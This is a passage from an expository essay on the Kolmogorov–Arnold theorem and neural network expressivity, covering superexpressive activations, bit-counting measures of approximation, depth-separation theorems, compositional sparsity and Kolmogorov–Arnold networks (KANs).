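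Ismailov conjectures that $3n+1$ is the smallest number of hidden units with which a network of any depth can approximate every continuous function of $n\ge2$ variables. The formula does not show that $3n+1$ units are enough, because for two inputs it has 15 units, not 7. The support for the lower bound is also indirect. It comes from Sternfeld's theorem that an exact formula needs $2n+1$ outer terms if the same inner functions must work for every target function. A network that only approximates can use different inner functions for each target.

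### Which activation functions make this possible

No activation function in common use has this property. *Elementary superexpressive activations* proves that it fails for the ReLU, the step function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, tanh, the Gaussian and many others, with any fixed number of units in any number of layers.

The proof works by counting sign changes. A ReLU network with one input and a fixed number of units has a limited number of straight pieces, so it can cross zero only a limited number of times. A theorem by Askold Khovanskii gives a similar limit for functions built from exponentials, logarithms and polynomials. But $\sin((N+1)\pi x)$ changes sign $N$ times on the unit interval, so for large $N$ such a network cannot approximate it well. With these activation functions, two hidden layers of fixed size fail just as one does, so any advantage of depth must lie in how quickly the number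 of units grows.

The limit does not apply to sine, because sine crosses zero infinitely often. The paper shows that networks of fixed size with sine and arcsine as activation functions can approximate every continuous function. It proves this for one input and then uses the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem to extend the result to several inputs. It also gives a single increasing, bounded function, pieced together from elementary formulas, that is enough as the only activation function. The paper leaves open whether sine alone is enough.

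An even smaller example appears in Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, who simplified it from earlier work. The functions

$$\theta_1\cos\big(\theta_2\cos(\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor)\big),$$

where $\lfloor t\rfloor$ is $t$ rounded down to a whole number, come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on $[0,1]$, although they have only three parameters. The rounding divides the interval into pieces numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and $\theta_3$ sets how many there are. The amplitude is $\theta_1$. The remaining parameter, $\theta_2$, has to produce the right value on every piece at once.

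This is possible because the numbers $\cos0,\cos1,\cos2,\dots$ are rationally independent. As $\theta_2$ grows, the products $\theta_2\cos0,\ \theta_2\cos1,\dots$ move around the circle at unrelated speeds and eventually come close to any combination of positions we want. But the $\theta_2$ we need may be very large. If each of ten pieces is right to within 1% of the range about one time in a hundred, all ten are right at once about once in $10^{20}$ tries, so $\theta_2$ will typically have about 20 digits. *Elementary superexpressive activations* describes finding the parameter in its own similar construction as practically infeasible even for fairly few values.

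### The information in a single bias

A network with a stored list of functions has the same problem. To select one of $N$ functions, a bias must be able to take $N$ different values, which requires about $\log_2N$ bits. The precision needed therefore depends on how many functions the list must contain.

Approximating every function on the unit square with Lipschitz constant 1 to within 0.01 requires at least $2^{2401}$ different networks. If we divide the square into 49 × 49 cells and put a pyramid with slope 1 and height 1/98 on each, pointing either up or down, we get $2^{2401}$ such functions. Any two of them differ by 1/49, or about 0.0204, at the centre of some cell, so no single network can be within 0.01 of both.

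In Ismailov's formula, this distinction depends on $\zeta$ alone. Because the stored polynomials lie on intervals that start at odd numbers, the largest shift has more than 700 digits. For comparison, a lookup table with the same error has 2,500 entries. By the same argument, a single bias needs $49^{10}$ bits for ten variables, which is about $8\times10^{16}$ bits, or 10,000 terabytes.

The explicit list needs much more precision than this bound requires. The polynomial $t^2+t/10$ is number $7\cdot2^{1025}+1$ on Guliyev and Ismailov's 2016 list, so the shift that selects it is about $5\times10^{309}$. That number takes 1,029 bits to write and is too large for double-precision arithmetic to represent, even though the polynomial is a quadratic with two simple coefficients.

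Standard double-precision arithmetic fails long before that, because its numbers have only 53 significant bits. Beyond $2^{53}$, or about $9\times10^{15}$, neighbouring numbers are at least 2 apart, so if we add a shift this large to an input between 0 and 1, rounding loses the input. The network can then select the right polynomial but not evaluate it. Poggio and Girosi's complaint about the number of bits in the outer function therefore applies here too, except that the bits are now in a bias instead of the activation function.

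Having few parameters also does not prevent a network from fitting noise. UC San Diego's *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way with two labels. A network of fixed size with a stored list of polynomials can fit any labels on any finite set of points, so its VC dimension is infinite. Bounds on the number of examples needed for learning often depend on the VC dimension, and those bounds give no guarantee for this network.

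The same page slightly overstates the power of a one-parameter example, the sign of $\sin(\theta x)$, in describing it as able to fit any labels on any data set. No $\theta$ gives the signs plus, plus, minus, plus at the points 1, 2, 3 and 4. The VC dimension is still infinite, because for every $N$ some set of $N$ points allows all labellings.

### Claims to beat the curse of dimensionality

Several papers claim that networks can avoid or at least reduce the exponential growth with $n$. Some assume a special activation function, and others assume a well-behaved outer function.

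Zuowei Shen, Haizhao Yang and Shijun Zhang took the first route in 2021, with three hidden layers and the activation functions $\lfloor t\rfloor$, $2^t$ and a step. The targets can be any Lipschitz functions, and the error falls exponentially as the network grows. Rounding down gives every cell of a grid a number, much as in Schmidt-Hieber's network. A few units can then read stored information for that cell, because the $k$-th binary digit of a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is

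$$\lfloor2^k\theta\rfloor-2\lfloor2^{k-1}\theta\rfloor.$$

For $\theta=0.625$, which is 0.101 in binary, this gives 1, 0 and 1. A single weight can therefore hold one digit for every cell of the grid if it has as many digits as the grid has cells. This approach doesn't need the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, since discontinuous functions can number the cells directly.

The second group does use the theorem. Hadrien Montanelli and Haizhao Yang (2020) restrict their result to target functions with outer functions that deep ReLU networks can approximate efficiently. Ming-Jun Lai and Zhaiming Shen (2021) assume a Lipschitz outer function. Juncai He (2023) combines the theorem with an efficient way to build piecewise linear functions from ReLU units. The accuracy again depends on how fast the outer function can change.

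A Lipschitz outer function greatly reduces the number of pieces an approximation needs. Suppose its Lipschitz constant is 1, there are ten inputs, and the hidden sums lie between 0 and 1. The formula has 21 outer terms. If we replace the outer function with straight pieces of length $h$, each term is off by at most $h/2$, so 1,050 pieces keep the total error within 0.01. A grid with the same error for a Lipschitz target has $50^{10}$ cells, or about $10^{17}$.

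But the two figures apply to different sets of targets. The inner functions are fixed, so a target with a Lipschitz outer function contains no more information than a Lipschitz function of one variable. By the counting argument from the first objection, some Lipschitz functions of ten variables have no outer functions with a Hölder exponent above 1/10, so assuming a Lipschitz outer function excludes them.

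The permitted targets come arbitrarily close to every continuous function, because we can replace any continuous outer function by a nearby Lipschitz one. But the Lipschitz constant may have to grow as the targets get closer, and the number of pieces grows with it. These results show that some functions of many variables are easy to approximate. They don't tell us how to recognize such functions from $f$ itself, because the assumption is about an outer function that we would first have to construct.

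### Counting bits instead of parameters

Mao and Xu propose comparing methods by the number of bits they store. With $B$ bits, a method can describe at most $2^B$ approximations. They therefore use the metric entropy $\epsilon_B$ of a set of functions, which is the smallest radius for which $2^B$ balls cover the whole set. They prove that $\epsilon_B$ equals the best worst-case error that $B$ bits allow. This bound holds for every method, including networks with stored polynomials, because it doesn't depend on how the method turns the bits into a function.

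They then convert known results about parameters into results about bits by working out how precisely each of a method's $N$ parameters must be stored to preserve the error. The table gives their rates without constant factors, with error measured as a root mean square. "Barron functions" here means limits of weighted averages of positive or negative ReLU units with bounded weights.

| Method and targets | Error with $N$ parameters | Error with $B$ bits | Best possible with $B$ bits |
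|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, targets with $r$ derivatives | $N^{-r/n}$ | $(B/\log B)^{-r/n}$ | $B^{-r/n}$ |
| One hidden layer of ReLU units, Barron functions | $N^{-\frac12-\frac{3}{2n}}$ | $(B/\log B)^{-\frac12-\frac{3}{2n}}$ | $B^{-\frac12-\frac{3}{2n}}$ |
| Deep ReLU networks, targets with $r$ derivatives | $N^{-2r/n}$ | $B^{-2r/(3n)}$ | $B^{-r/n}$ |

The second row covers Barron functions, the best-known case in which networks seem to escape the curse of dimensionality. The exponent never falls below ½ for any number of inputs, which Mao and Xu attribute to the target functions. For ten inputs the exponent is 0.65, the same as for functions with 6.5 derivatives (fractional orders are allowed). Barron functions of ten variables are therefore about as easy to describe as very smooth functions, which polynomials approximate at the same rate.

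In the third row, depth seems to double the exponent, since networks of constant width with $N$ parameters achieve a rate of $N^{-2r/n}$ where classical methods reach only $N^{-r/n}$. But small errors in the weights can grow from layer to layer, and in the construction Mao and Xu analyse, the weights can grow exponentially with depth. So they allow on the order of $N^2$ bits for each parameter, or $N^3$ in total. Measured in bits, the guaranteed rate is then worse than that of polynomials. Mao and Xu note that a better construction may need fewer bits, so this row does not prove that deep networks are inferior. The last column does rule out any method with a better exponent than $r/n$.

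By this measure, the networks of fixed size lose their apparent advantage. The three-parameter formula has an arbitrarily small error with $N=3$, and Mao and Xu take this as a sign that the number of parameters alone is not a meaningful measure of efficiency. Maiorov and Pinkus's network also stays the same size as the error shrinks, but the number of bits in its weights and biases has to grow at least as fast as the metric entropy requires.

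Mao and Xu conclude that "the fundamental limitation in approximation is not dimension" but the complexity of the target functions, measured in bits. This convincingly explains why some functions of many variables are easy to approximate. But the curse of dimensionality remains for functions with a fixed number of derivatives, because the number of variables, $n$, is still in the exponent of the best possible rate. With two derivatives and an error of 0.01, and ignoring constants, that rate requires 100 bits for two variables, $10^{10}$ for ten and $10^{20}$ for twenty.

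## What the theorem does and does not show about depth

To justify depth by what networks can represent, we have to show that extra layers greatly reduce the network size needed to approximate some useful class of functions, with the kinds of units that people use in practice. This takes an upper bound, showing that a deeper network of moderate size can reach a given accuracy, and a lower bound, showing that every shallower network of the same accuracy is far larger.

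The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem does not supply this pair of bounds. It applies equally to all continuous functions, so it does not identify those for which depth helps. The formula has five terms for the sum $x_1+x_2$, just as it does for the most irregular continuous function on the square. It also has two hidden layers for every target function, so it gives no reason to add a third. KANs with more layers go beyond the theorem. Maiorov and Pinkus used the theorem to derive a gap between one and two hidden layers, but only for activation functions that nobody uses in practice. Schmidt-Hieber interprets the theorem as a deep network but does not give a lower bound.

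Proofs of both bounds for ordinary units appeared in 2015 and 2016. They do not rely on the theorem, but in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) thanks Rastislav Telgársky for an introduction to the topic through Kolmogorov's result.

### Composing a tent function with itself

Telgarsky's example starts from a function that two ReLU units can compute,

$$T(x)=\sigma(2x)-\sigma(4x-2).$$

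On the unit interval, the graph of $T$ is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 at $x=½$ and falls back to 0. As $x$ moves from 0 to ½, $T(x)$ runs through the whole interval from 0 to 1, so $T(T(x))$ rises and falls once. It does the same as $x$ moves from ½ to 1, which gives two peaks and four straight pieces in total. Every further application of $T$ doubles both numbers, so $k$ applications give $2^{k-1}$ peaks and $2^k$ pieces. Each application adds one hidden layer of two units.

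For $k=10$, a network with ten hidden layers and 20 units computes a sawtooth with 512 peaks and 1,024 pieces. A network with one hidden layer needs 1,024 units to compute the same sawtooth. Each of its units adds at most one corner, so it needs 1,023 units for the corners and one more to set the initial slope.

Allowing an approximation hardly reduces the number of units needed. A network with an error below ½ must be above ½ at all 512 peaks and below ½ at the 513 zeros, so it crosses the height ½ at least 1,024 times. Each straight piece can cross that height only once, so the network needs at least 1,024 pieces and therefore still at least 1,023 units. If an error of exactly ½ is allowed, the constant function ½ is enough.

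Petersen and Zech explain the difference by comparing how addition and composition affect the number of pieces. Adding functions with $p$ and $q$ pieces gives at most $p+q-1$ pieces, while composing them can give $pq$. A ReLU network with one input and $L$ hidden layers of $w$ units therefore has at most $(2w)^L$ pieces, a bound that grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

We can also build the sawtooth at intermediate depths by having each hidden layer compute several compositions at once. With two hidden layers and $k=10$, each layer uses 32 units to compute five compositions, which form a sawtooth with 32 pieces.

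| Hidden layers | Units for $k=10$ | Units for $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 64 | 2,048 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 |

For $k=10$, the second layer accounts for most of the reduction in network size. But as $k$ grows, a network of any fixed depth eventually has to be larger than a deeper one. This gives a reason to use more than two layers, which the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem cannot provide.

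Telgarsky's theorem extends the lower bound to the average error and to every depth. For each $k$, some ReLU network with $2k^3+7$ hidden layers and $3k^3+12$ units differs by at least 1/64 on average from every ReLU network with fewer than $k$ hidden layers and at most $2^k$ units. When $k=10$, the deeper network has 2,007 hidden layers and 3,012 units, while the shallower ones have at most nine hidden layers and 1,024 units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a version in which the deeper network needs only on the order of $k^2$ layers.

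### Is the sawtooth a relevant function?

The weak point of this argument is that we may not need such functions. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) notes that the sawtooth's Lipschitz constant is exactly $2^k$, so for $k=10$, changing the input by a thousandth can take the output from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the advantage of depth disappears if we measure a network's size by a norm of its weights instead of its number of units, because that norm grows exponentially with $k$ at every depth.

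Deep networks also don't produce many pieces by default. Petersen and Zech compare two randomly initialized networks with two inputs. One has two hidden layers of ten units each and produces 114 pieces, while the other has five hidden layers of five units each and produces 110. If the slopes inside the network stay bounded, the expected number of pieces along a line grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers times the number of units, not exponentially.

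The better defence of the sawtooth is that it helps to compute ordinary functions. Write $T_j$ for $T$ composed $j$ times. Dmitry Yarotsky found that

$$x^2\approx x-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{T_j(x)}{4^j},$$

where the right-hand side joins $2^k+1$ equally spaced points on the parabola with straight lines. Each additional hidden layer, with three units, divides the error by four. Nine hidden layers with 27 units bring it below one millionth. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 353 units for this, since a straight line on an interval of length $h$ cannot come closer to $x^2$ than $h^2/8$.

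Networks that can approximate squares can also approximate products, and therefore polynomials. Petersen and Zech use this to prove a separation between networks of growing and bounded depth for a relevant class of functions, the analytic functions of one variable that are not linear, such as $\sin x$ or $e^x$. If the depth may grow, ReLU networks with $N$ parameters reach an error of at most $Ce^{-\beta\sqrt N}$ for some constants $C$ and $\beta$. With at most $L$ hidden layers, the error is at least a constant times $N^{-2L}$.

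However, this gap is specific to ReLU units. With a smooth activation function, the difference method of Leshno and colleagues can approximate $x^2$ to any accuracy with only two units in one hidden layer, plus a constant, although the output weights grow as the error shrinks.

### A function of the distance from the origin

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved a separation between one and two hidden layers that holds for nearly all activation functions in use, including sigmoidal ones. Their target is approximately a function of the distance from the origin. In terms of the number of variables $n$, the theorem is:

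*There are constants $c,C>0$ such that, for every $n>C$, some function $g$ with values between −2 and 2 and some probability distribution of the inputs have these properties. A network with two hidden layers of width at most a constant times $n^{19/4}$ computes $g$. Every network with one hidden layer of width at most $ce^{cn}$ has a mean squared error of at least $c$.*

The upper bound is easy to see. The first hidden layer approximates the squares $x_1^2,\dots,x_n^2$, whose sum is the squared distance, and the second applies a one-variable function to that sum:

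$$g(x)\approx\Phi(x_1^2+\dots+x_n^2).$$

This has the form of Kolmogorov's formula, with one term instead of $2n+1$ and with $x^2$ as the inner function. The lower bound makes it evidence for depth, and that bound does not follow from the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem.

The proof of the lower bound uses Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into waves of different directions and frequencies. A hidden unit is a ridge function, so it contains waves in only one direction. Eldan and Shamir choose the distribution of the inputs so that, once the errors are weighted by it, the waves of each unit fill a thin tube through the origin. Far from the origin, where the high frequencies lie, $m$ tubes cover at most about $me^{-n}$ of all directions. A function of the distance is the same in every direction, so its high-frequency waves spread evenly over all directions, and the tubes miss most of these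 waves unless $m$ is exponentially large. As in the earlier arguments about ridge functions, each unit may have its own activation function, even one chosen to suit the target.

The theorem describes growth rates and is of little use for judging any particular network. Its constants are unspecified, and $n^{19/4}$ is about three billion for $n=100$. The result also depends on the input distribution. Safran (2026) points out in *Every Layer Counts* that the original distribution has heavy tails, and cites a contrasting result by Hsu and others for inputs uniform on the cube from −1 to 1. For those inputs, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate every function with a fixed Lipschitz constant to any fixed accuracy. The second layer saves an exponential number of units only when the target is steeper, the required accuracy is higher or the distribution is less even.

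*Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* (2026) assumes normally distributed inputs, a more natural choice. For a root mean square error of $\varepsilon$, the paper's network with two hidden layers has a width of at most a constant times $n^{5/2}(n+\ln(1/\varepsilon))/\varepsilon$, according to a statement in the proof checker Lean.

### More than two hidden layers

For a decade after these papers, nobody could prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower network had two or more hidden layers. The depth of Telgarsky's deeper network grows with $k$, and Eldan and Shamir's argument applies only when the shallower network has one hidden layer. In August 2026 Safran proved such a gap for ReLU networks. For every $L\ge1$, there is a function of $n$ variables, with values between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant 1, that a network with $L+1$ hidden layers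 of width on the order of $n^4$ computes exactly. Any network with $L$ hidden layers and width at most $2^n/(2nL)$ has a mean squared error of at least 1/24 on this function. For 50 variables, a width of some constant times six million is enough with three hidden layers, while two hidden layers leave at least this error up to a width of 5.6 trillion.

The drawback is an unnatural set of inputs, all at a distance from the origin that grows exponentially with $n$. We can shrink them to ordinary size, but then the function becomes exponentially steep, like the sawtooth.

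A more natural version is hard to prove. Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir showed that proving a similar gap for well-behaved functions and inputs, when the shallower network has three or more hidden layers, would settle long-open questions about threshold circuits, which are networks of step-function units with binary inputs. So for these depths we have a proof that another layer can help, but not yet one for the kind of functions people usually want to learn.

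Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, avoid large inputs by using only 0 and 1. They give a function of $n$ inputs that a network of constant width and about $n$ layers computes exactly. Any network with $L$ layers of width $w$ that computes it exactly must have $w^L$ at least proportional to $2^n$. With 100 inputs and ten layers, the width must be at least about 1,000. But the result depends on exact outputs. Krishnan and Mossel note that if the output is truncated, even at exponential precision, threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute it.

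### Exact representation by ReLU networks

Kolmogorov's theorem is about exact representation, which can also be studied for ReLU networks. The functions these networks can compute are exactly the continuous piecewise linear ones, and the question about depth is how many hidden layers are needed to represent all of them.

The standard test case is the maximum. One hidden layer computes the maximum of two numbers, because

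$$\max(a,b)=\sigma(a-b)+\sigma(b)-\sigma(-b).$$

A knockout tournament then handles four numbers with two hidden layers, eight with three, and a thousand with ten.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot exactly compute the maximum of three numbers. For example, the graph of $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$ has creases along three rays that meet at the origin. One of them runs along $x_1=x_2$, but only where both inputs are positive. The output of a hidden unit creases by the same amount along an entire straight line, so no sum of units can have a crease that stops at the origin.

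Christoph Hertrich and others conjectured that two hidden layers could not represent the maximum of five numbers. Safran reports that Bakaev and others refuted this, and that Rueß and others then showed that two hidden layers can represent the maximum of ten numbers, as well as every piecewise linear function of up to nine variables. Nobody knows whether two can represent the maximum of eleven numbers, so it is possible that two are always enough, as they are in Kolmogorov's formula.

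Even then, a third hidden layer could be worth having because it can make the network much smaller. Safran's paper also gives functions on the unit cube, with a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt n$, that a network with three hidden layers of polynomial width can compute exactly. A network with two hidden layers needs exponentially many units in its first layer to do the same. These functions are much better behaved than the ones in Safran's approximation theorem, but the lower bound applies only to networks that compute them exactly at every point.

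### Compositional sparsity

In 1989 Poggio and Girosi doubted that compositions of simpler functions form a large and interesting class. Poggio has since argued that such compositions include practically every function worth learning. Tang (2025), in *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, lists composition as one of two common explanations for the success of deep networks in high dimensions. The other is that real data lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

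Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that Poggio co-wrote, call a function of $n$ variables compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many functions, each of which depends on at most $c$ variables, for some small constant $c$. An example with eight variables and $c=2$ is the binary tree

$$f=h_7\big(h_5(h_1(x_1,x_2),h_2(x_3,x_4)),\;h_6(h_3(x_5,x_6),h_4(x_7,x_8))\big).$$

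According to approximation rates from Poggio and others, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-n}$ parameters to approximate a function of $n$ variables with error $\varepsilon$. A deep network whose connections follow the function's compositional structure needs about $n\varepsilon^{-2}$. For eight variables and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these rates give $10^8$ and 800 parameters, ignoring constants.

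We can check the idea with lookup tables. Suppose every part $h_i$ takes values between 0 and 1 and changes by no more than the larger of the changes in its two inputs. Then $f$ has the same property, and a single table for $f$ with an error of 0.1 needs five cells per axis, or $5^8=390{,}625$ entries. If we instead store the seven parts separately, errors add up over the three levels, so each part must be accurate to 0.1/3. That takes 15 cells per axis, or 225 entries per part and 1,575 in total. For 16 variables, the single table needs about $1.5\times10^{11}$ entries, while the separate tables need 6,000 in total.

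The saving depends on how much the parts amplify errors in their inputs. If each part can double those errors and adds its own error of $\delta$, the total error can grow to $7\delta$ after three levels and to about a million times $\delta$ after 20.

The comparison with shallow networks is also weaker than it looks, because the rate $\varepsilon^{-n}$ is the best possible for general functions of $n$ variables but not for every compositional one. For example, the sum $x_1+\dots+x_8$ is a binary tree of additions, and a shallow network computes it with two ReLU units. To show that depth helps with compositional functions, we need a lower bound on the size of shallow networks for specific functions of this kind. Such bounds exist for Eldan and Shamir's function, which is composed of $n$ squares, $n-1$ additions and one outer function, and for the sawtooth, which is a chain of $k$ tents. Poggio's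 explanation therefore relies heavily on the depth-separation theorems, and his *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (2025) cites both.

### Rough parts for every function, good parts for some

By the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, every continuous function meets the definition of compositional sparsity, taken literally. For eight variables, Kolmogorov's formula consists of 136 inner functions, 17 outer functions and 135 additions. Each of these 288 parts has at most two inputs, and the number of parts grows only like $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of variables.

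The definition becomes useful once we also require the parts to be smooth or Lipschitz, a condition the rates depend on. The class is then much smaller. By the counting argument behind Vitushkin's theorem, most Lipschitz functions of eight variables cannot be written as trees of Lipschitz functions of two variables.

The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem guarantees that every continuous function can be written as a composition, but the parts can be so rough that approximating them takes as many parameters as approximating the function directly. Only some functions are compositionally sparse with smooth parts, and for those the composition does save parameters. An explanation of why depth helps has to rely on a property like this, which only some functions have, because no method can approximate all continuous functions with few parameters.

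### Efficiently computable functions

Poggio and Maia Fraser claimed in 2024 that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently is compositionally sparse, and Danhofer and colleagues published a proof. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps grows at most polynomially with input size.

The proof follows a computation step by step. In a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, the content of each memory cell after a step depends only on the previous contents of that cell and its two neighbours. A computation of 1,000 steps therefore fits in a table of about a million entries, each a simple function of three earlier ones. Poggio replaces each function with a small group of ReLU or sigmoidal units and obtains a deep network of polynomial size.

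This is a much stronger statement than Kolmogorov's about the network size required. However, the functions it composes are logical operations on bits, not smooth functions of real numbers, so the rate $n\varepsilon^{-2}$ does not apply to them. The proof instead gives a network whose size is polynomial in the number of bits. In Poggio's theorem, the network also receives the bits of each input rather than the input itself, so it avoids the errors of Schmidt-Hieber's digit-reading layers.

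The result resolves the doubt raised in 1989 about whether compositions form a large class of functions. It doesn't show that every efficiently computable function needs depth, since addition is efficiently computable and doesn't need it.

### From existence to learning

Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find a small network even if one exists. They cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. If there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, then no efficient method can learn all functions with small circuits from examples. Modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist. The class of compositionally sparse functions includes all functions with small circuits, so under this assumption it is too broad for any efficient method to learn every function in it.

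They reply that many smaller classes are learnable. One consists of staircase functions, in which each complicated term extends a simpler one, so gradient descent can learn the terms one after another. Learning also becomes easier if the examples include intermediate results, because the network can then learn each part separately. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that this is why language models do better when they write out their reasoning.

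*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) extends the argument for depth from the existence of a suitable network to its training, for one class of functions. Networks of logarithmic depth can efficiently learn these "deep quadratic functions", but networks of constant depth and polynomial width cannot even approximate them.

*Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) addresses a separate question, how many examples learning takes. It bounds the error of the network that fits $N$ examples best among all networks whose weight norm stays below a given limit. Unlike earlier bounds, this one allows more parameters than examples, as in most modern networks. The table applies the paper's formulas to Lipschitz functions and omits constants and logarithms.

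| Targets | Squared error, 8 variables | Squared error, 128 variables |
|---|---|---|
| All Lipschitz functions, best possible | $N^{-1/5}$ | $N^{-1/65}$ |
| Binary trees of Lipschitz functions, earlier bounds with fewer parameters than examples | $N^{-1/2}$ | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| Binary trees of Lipschitz functions, Huang and colleagues | $N^{-1/20}$ | $N^{-1/44}$ |

With eight variables, halving the squared error takes 32 times as many examples in the first row, four times as many in the second and about a million times as many in the third. So for eight variables the new guarantee is weaker than what is achievable without any composition. It becomes stronger than the first row only at around 80 variables. Huang and colleagues say that neither of the two estimates behind their bound is known to be sharp, so the true rate may be much better. The bound also assumes that training finds the best-fitting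 network, which gradient descent may not do.

The other objection is that we usually don't know the composition. The rate $n\varepsilon^{-2}$ assumes a network whose connections follow the composition, but eight inputs can be arranged in a balanced binary tree in 315 ways, and 16 inputs in more than 600 million.

One answer is that a fully connected network contains all these trees, since it can set the unneeded weights to zero. The bound of Huang and colleagues uses such networks and requires knowing only the depth and the norm, not the tree. Another answer is to build a plausible guess about the tree into the network. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, connect each unit to only a small patch of the layer before it, and Danhofer and colleagues attribute their success to this restriction. They also cite evidence that gradient descent can identify which inputs matter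 in the first layer. They list as open questions whether it can find the intermediate functions on its own and which of the many possible compositions of a function a network would arrive at.

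## Can training find such representations?

The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem guarantees that a formula exists, but a network trained on examples may never come close to it. In recent work, Liu and colleagues built a trainable network, the KAN, with the structure of Kolmogorov's formula, and Freedman proposed searching ordinary trained networks for a pattern found in Kolmogorov's inner functions.

### A network with the shape of the formula

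A KAN layer turns one list of numbers into another. It has a separate one-variable function for every pair of an input $x_p$ and an output $y_q$, and each output is a plain sum:

$$y_q=\sum_{p}\varphi_{qp}(x_p).$$

Kolmogorov's inner functions form such a layer with $n$ inputs and $2n+1$ outputs, and the outer functions form a second layer with $2n+1$ inputs and one output. Liu and colleagues write this shape as $[n,2n+1,1]$. For two variables it is $[2,5,1]$, which has ten inner functions and five outer ones. A KAN learns all fifteen, whereas the theorem fixes the ten inner ones in advance.

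Training can adjust only finitely many numbers, so each function is a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs*, write it as

$$\varphi(x)=w\,\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}+\sum_i c_i\,B_i(x).$$

The $B_i$ are fixed bumps, each nonzero on only a few neighbouring intervals of a grid, and training adjusts $w$ and the $c_i$. A grid with $G$ intervals and cubic pieces has $G+3$ bumps. A finer grid allows sharper bends, and one can switch to it partway through training by fitting the finer spline to the coarser one. A list of coefficients now describes each outer function, which answers Poggio and Girosi's complaint that these functions have no fixed form.

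According to *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, a model from 2003 had already trained adaptive cubic splines as both the inner and the outer functions in Kolmogorov's formula. Liu and colleagues' main addition was to stack more layers.

### More layers and the hope of smooth functions

Liu and colleagues largely accept the first objection for the theorem's own shape. They write that the one-variable functions can be non-smooth and even fractal, so training may be unable to find them. They also regard the shape $[n,2n+1,1]$ with smooth splines as too simple to approximate every function well in practice. In principle, this shape can approximate any continuous function if the grids are fine enough, because Kůrková's replacement argument also works for splines, but the grids may have to be enormous to approximate such rough functions accurately.

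"KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" responds to Girosi and Poggio by replacing the theorem's fixed width and depth with networks of any width and any number of layers. The paper expresses optimism that smooth representations exist for deeper networks, because most functions in science are smooth and compositionally sparse.

They tested this on one formula with four variables,

$$f(x)=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac12\big(\sin(\pi(x_1^2+x_2^2))+\sin(\pi(x_3^2+x_4^2))\big)\Big).$$

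A KAN of shape $[4,2,1,1]$ can follow the formula step by step. Its first layer squares the inputs and adds them in pairs, the second takes the sine of each sum and adds the results, and the third applies the exponential. The KAN it was compared with had the theorem's shape for four variables, $[4,9,1]$. If each function has its own unit, the first network has three hidden layers and the second has two.

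Both networks learned from 3,000 points with inputs between −1 and 1. Training took 250 optimization steps, 50 on each of five grids with 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 intervals. The deeper network learned smooth functions and had a lower error, which was similar on training and test points. The shallower one learned wildly oscillating functions on some of its connections and began to overfit on the fine grids.

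In the paper that revived interest in the theorem, the network with the theorem's shape behaved much as Girosi and Poggio had feared. The test is weaker as evidence for depth, because Liu and colleagues gave the deeper network the structure of the answer and the two networks also differ in size. The theorem's shape, $[4,9,1]$, has 45 functions, and the deeper network, $[4,2,1,1]$, has 11. On the finest grid, with cubic splines, that makes about 2,400 coefficients against 580. With 3,000 training points, we would expect the larger network to overfit more whatever its depth. There may also be a smooth formula of shape $[4,9,1]$ that training failed to find. Liu and colleagues concede that the benefits of deeper KANs are hard to prove.

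What they do prove is an approximation theorem. For the largest error, it comes to this:

*Suppose that a KAN whose functions all have $k+1$ continuous derivatives computes $f$ exactly. Then there is a constant $C$ such that, for every grid size $G$, a KAN of the same shape with splines of degree $k$ approximates $f$ to within $C\,G^{-(k+1)}$.*

With cubic splines, a grid ten times finer makes this bound 10,000 times smaller, regardless of the number of variables. But $C$ depends on $f$ and on the formula used to represent it, so the number of variables can still affect $C$.

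The approximation rate given by Liu and colleagues depends almost entirely on the assumption that the target function has a smooth formula. The 1957 theorem guarantees only a formula built from continuous functions, and Vitushkin's theorem shows that many smooth targets have no smooth formula. Liu and colleagues call their assumption a strong one and do not expect the rate to hold in every application. The result is useful for targets that satisfy the assumption, but it concerns how well splines approximate the one-variable functions in the formula. It does not need the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, because the formula is already assumed to exist.

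### What the theorem contributes to KANs

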